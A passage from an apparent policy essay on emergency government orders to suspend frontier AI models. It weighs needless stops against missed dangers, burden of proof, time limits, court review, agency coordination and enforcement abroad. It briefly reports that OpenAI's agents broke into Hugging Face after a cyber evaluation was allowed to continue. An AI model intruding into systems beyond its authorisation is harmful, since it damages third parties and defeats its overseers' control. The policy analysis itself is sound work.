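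### The two errors an official can make

On the evidence made public, the June suspension looks like a mistaken shutdown of a safe system. OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake on 27 June, when they failed to stop a dangerous one. They let a cyber evaluation continue after a security alert, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Better evidence reduces both missed dangers and needless stops, but with the same evidence an official can only reduce one by increasing the other. In this invented example, officials receive 100 warnings, 10 of them about dangerous systems, and each needless stop costs $1 billion. The table shows the total cost of three standards of proof when a missed danger costs $20 billion and when it costs $2 billion.

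| Standard of proof | Dangerous systems stopped, out of 10 | Safe systems stopped, out of 90 | Total cost if each miss costs $20 billion | Total cost if each miss costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 45 | $65 billion | $47 billion |
| Medium | 7 | 18 | $78 billion | $24 billion |
| High | 4 | 2 | $122 billion | $14 billion |

The best standard of proof for stopping a model is low when a missed danger would be catastrophic, even though five out of six stops would then be mistakes, and high when the harm is modest. The law could therefore require less proof to stop a model that might help make a virus than to stop one that might help commit fraud.

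In practice, Anthropic carried much of the burden of proof in June. It had to persuade officials that its model was acceptable, though it had no written account of what was wrong. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the government. The law could also let officials stop a model on weaker evidence than they would need to keep it offline, since they can learn more while it is stopped.

A time limit can make the low standard less costly. If a needless stop lasted 5 days instead of 20, it would cost $250 million instead of $1 billion, and the total in the top row would fall from $65 billion to about $31 billion. This assumes that investigators can identify the dangerous systems within five days. If they released two of the nine dangerous systems they had stopped, the total would rise to about $71 billion, more than without the limit. A short limit helps only if the government has enough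 skilled investigators to meet it.

A court can correct a mistaken order only if it reviews the order soon enough. Under the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, the June suspension would have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence was adequate. A compromise between such orders and the advance court approval in Anthropic's draft would let the order take effect immediately but require a judge to examine the classified evidence within three days.

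War on the Rocks argues that Congress should create a credible evaluator and a narrow emergency power that requires written findings, strict time limits and court review. Written findings would make it easier to see afterwards whether an official had ordered a needless shutdown or failed to prevent a catastrophe. Without them, officials may lean towards whichever error brings them less blame. That may be a needless shutdown, since its cost falls mostly on businesses, while an official who misses a catastrophe may lose their job. In an administration that wants AI to advance quickly, officials could instead face pressure not to order a shutdown.

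### Agencies with different priorities

In June, one department made the decision. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their agreement. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order, and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He said CAISI was responsible for them.

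Skipping the review saved time but may have deprived the government of useful advice. The order also cut off access to Mythos 5, which some organisations were using to find and fix flaws in their own software. Two weeks later, the government restored access for a group of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. An agency responsible for protecting power grids might have asked for that exception on the first day.

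More agencies would also bring more disagreements. The Department of War might want to keep using a model that Homeland Security wanted to stop. If every agency had a veto, any one of them could block an urgent order. Congress could instead give one official the power to act and give the others 48 hours to object while the model stayed offline. Congress would have to specify which official, because the two main bills give the power to different departments.

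### Servers and users abroad

The June order affected users around the world because Anthropic is an American company and controls who can use its models. A government's order against a foreign developer would be weaker. The United States could block a Chinese model from American cloud services, but the developer could keep running it in China. The European Commission can order an American company to withdraw a model from the European market, but agents running on servers in Virginia could still attack computers in Europe.

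Abrupt orders may also make future ones harder to enforce. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says allied governments learned from the June order that relying on American AI leaves them at America's mercy. Suppose a European government responds by requiring its hospitals' copy of Alder to run in a national data centre and forbidding the operator by law to interrupt the service. If the US government later ordered Alder shut down, the operator would have to disobey one government or the other.

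Allies could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to honour one another's emergency orders for 72 hours while they examine the evidence. Hospitals could be exempt or have a reserved backup. The United States would have to share evidence that it may prefer to keep secret, because a foreign government is unlikely to switch off an essential service without an explanation.

### What would settle the question

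Governments could test their officials' judgment before the next emergency. Researchers would prepare case files based on real incidents and false alarms, and give officials from several agencies a day to decide whether to stop the model in each one. This would show how often officials stopped a model over a false alarm or failed to stop one in a real incident. The researchers could also give different officials the same file with a different developer's name on it. If officials stopped the model 70 percent of the time when the file named Anthropic and 40 percent when it named OpenAI, the procedure would be too arbitrary to trust.

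Real orders could provide evidence too, if the law required the government to publish its reasons within a year, with secrets removed. Independent experts could then test the model again and judge whether the order had been necessary. A review of the June suspension could settle whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models. A court would have to decide in a new case whether use of a model is an export, unless Congress does so first.

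It is harder to test whether companies will obey a shutdown order. The toughest test would be an order to withdraw a company's most profitable model for six months while rivals took its customers, and no company faced anything like that in 2026.
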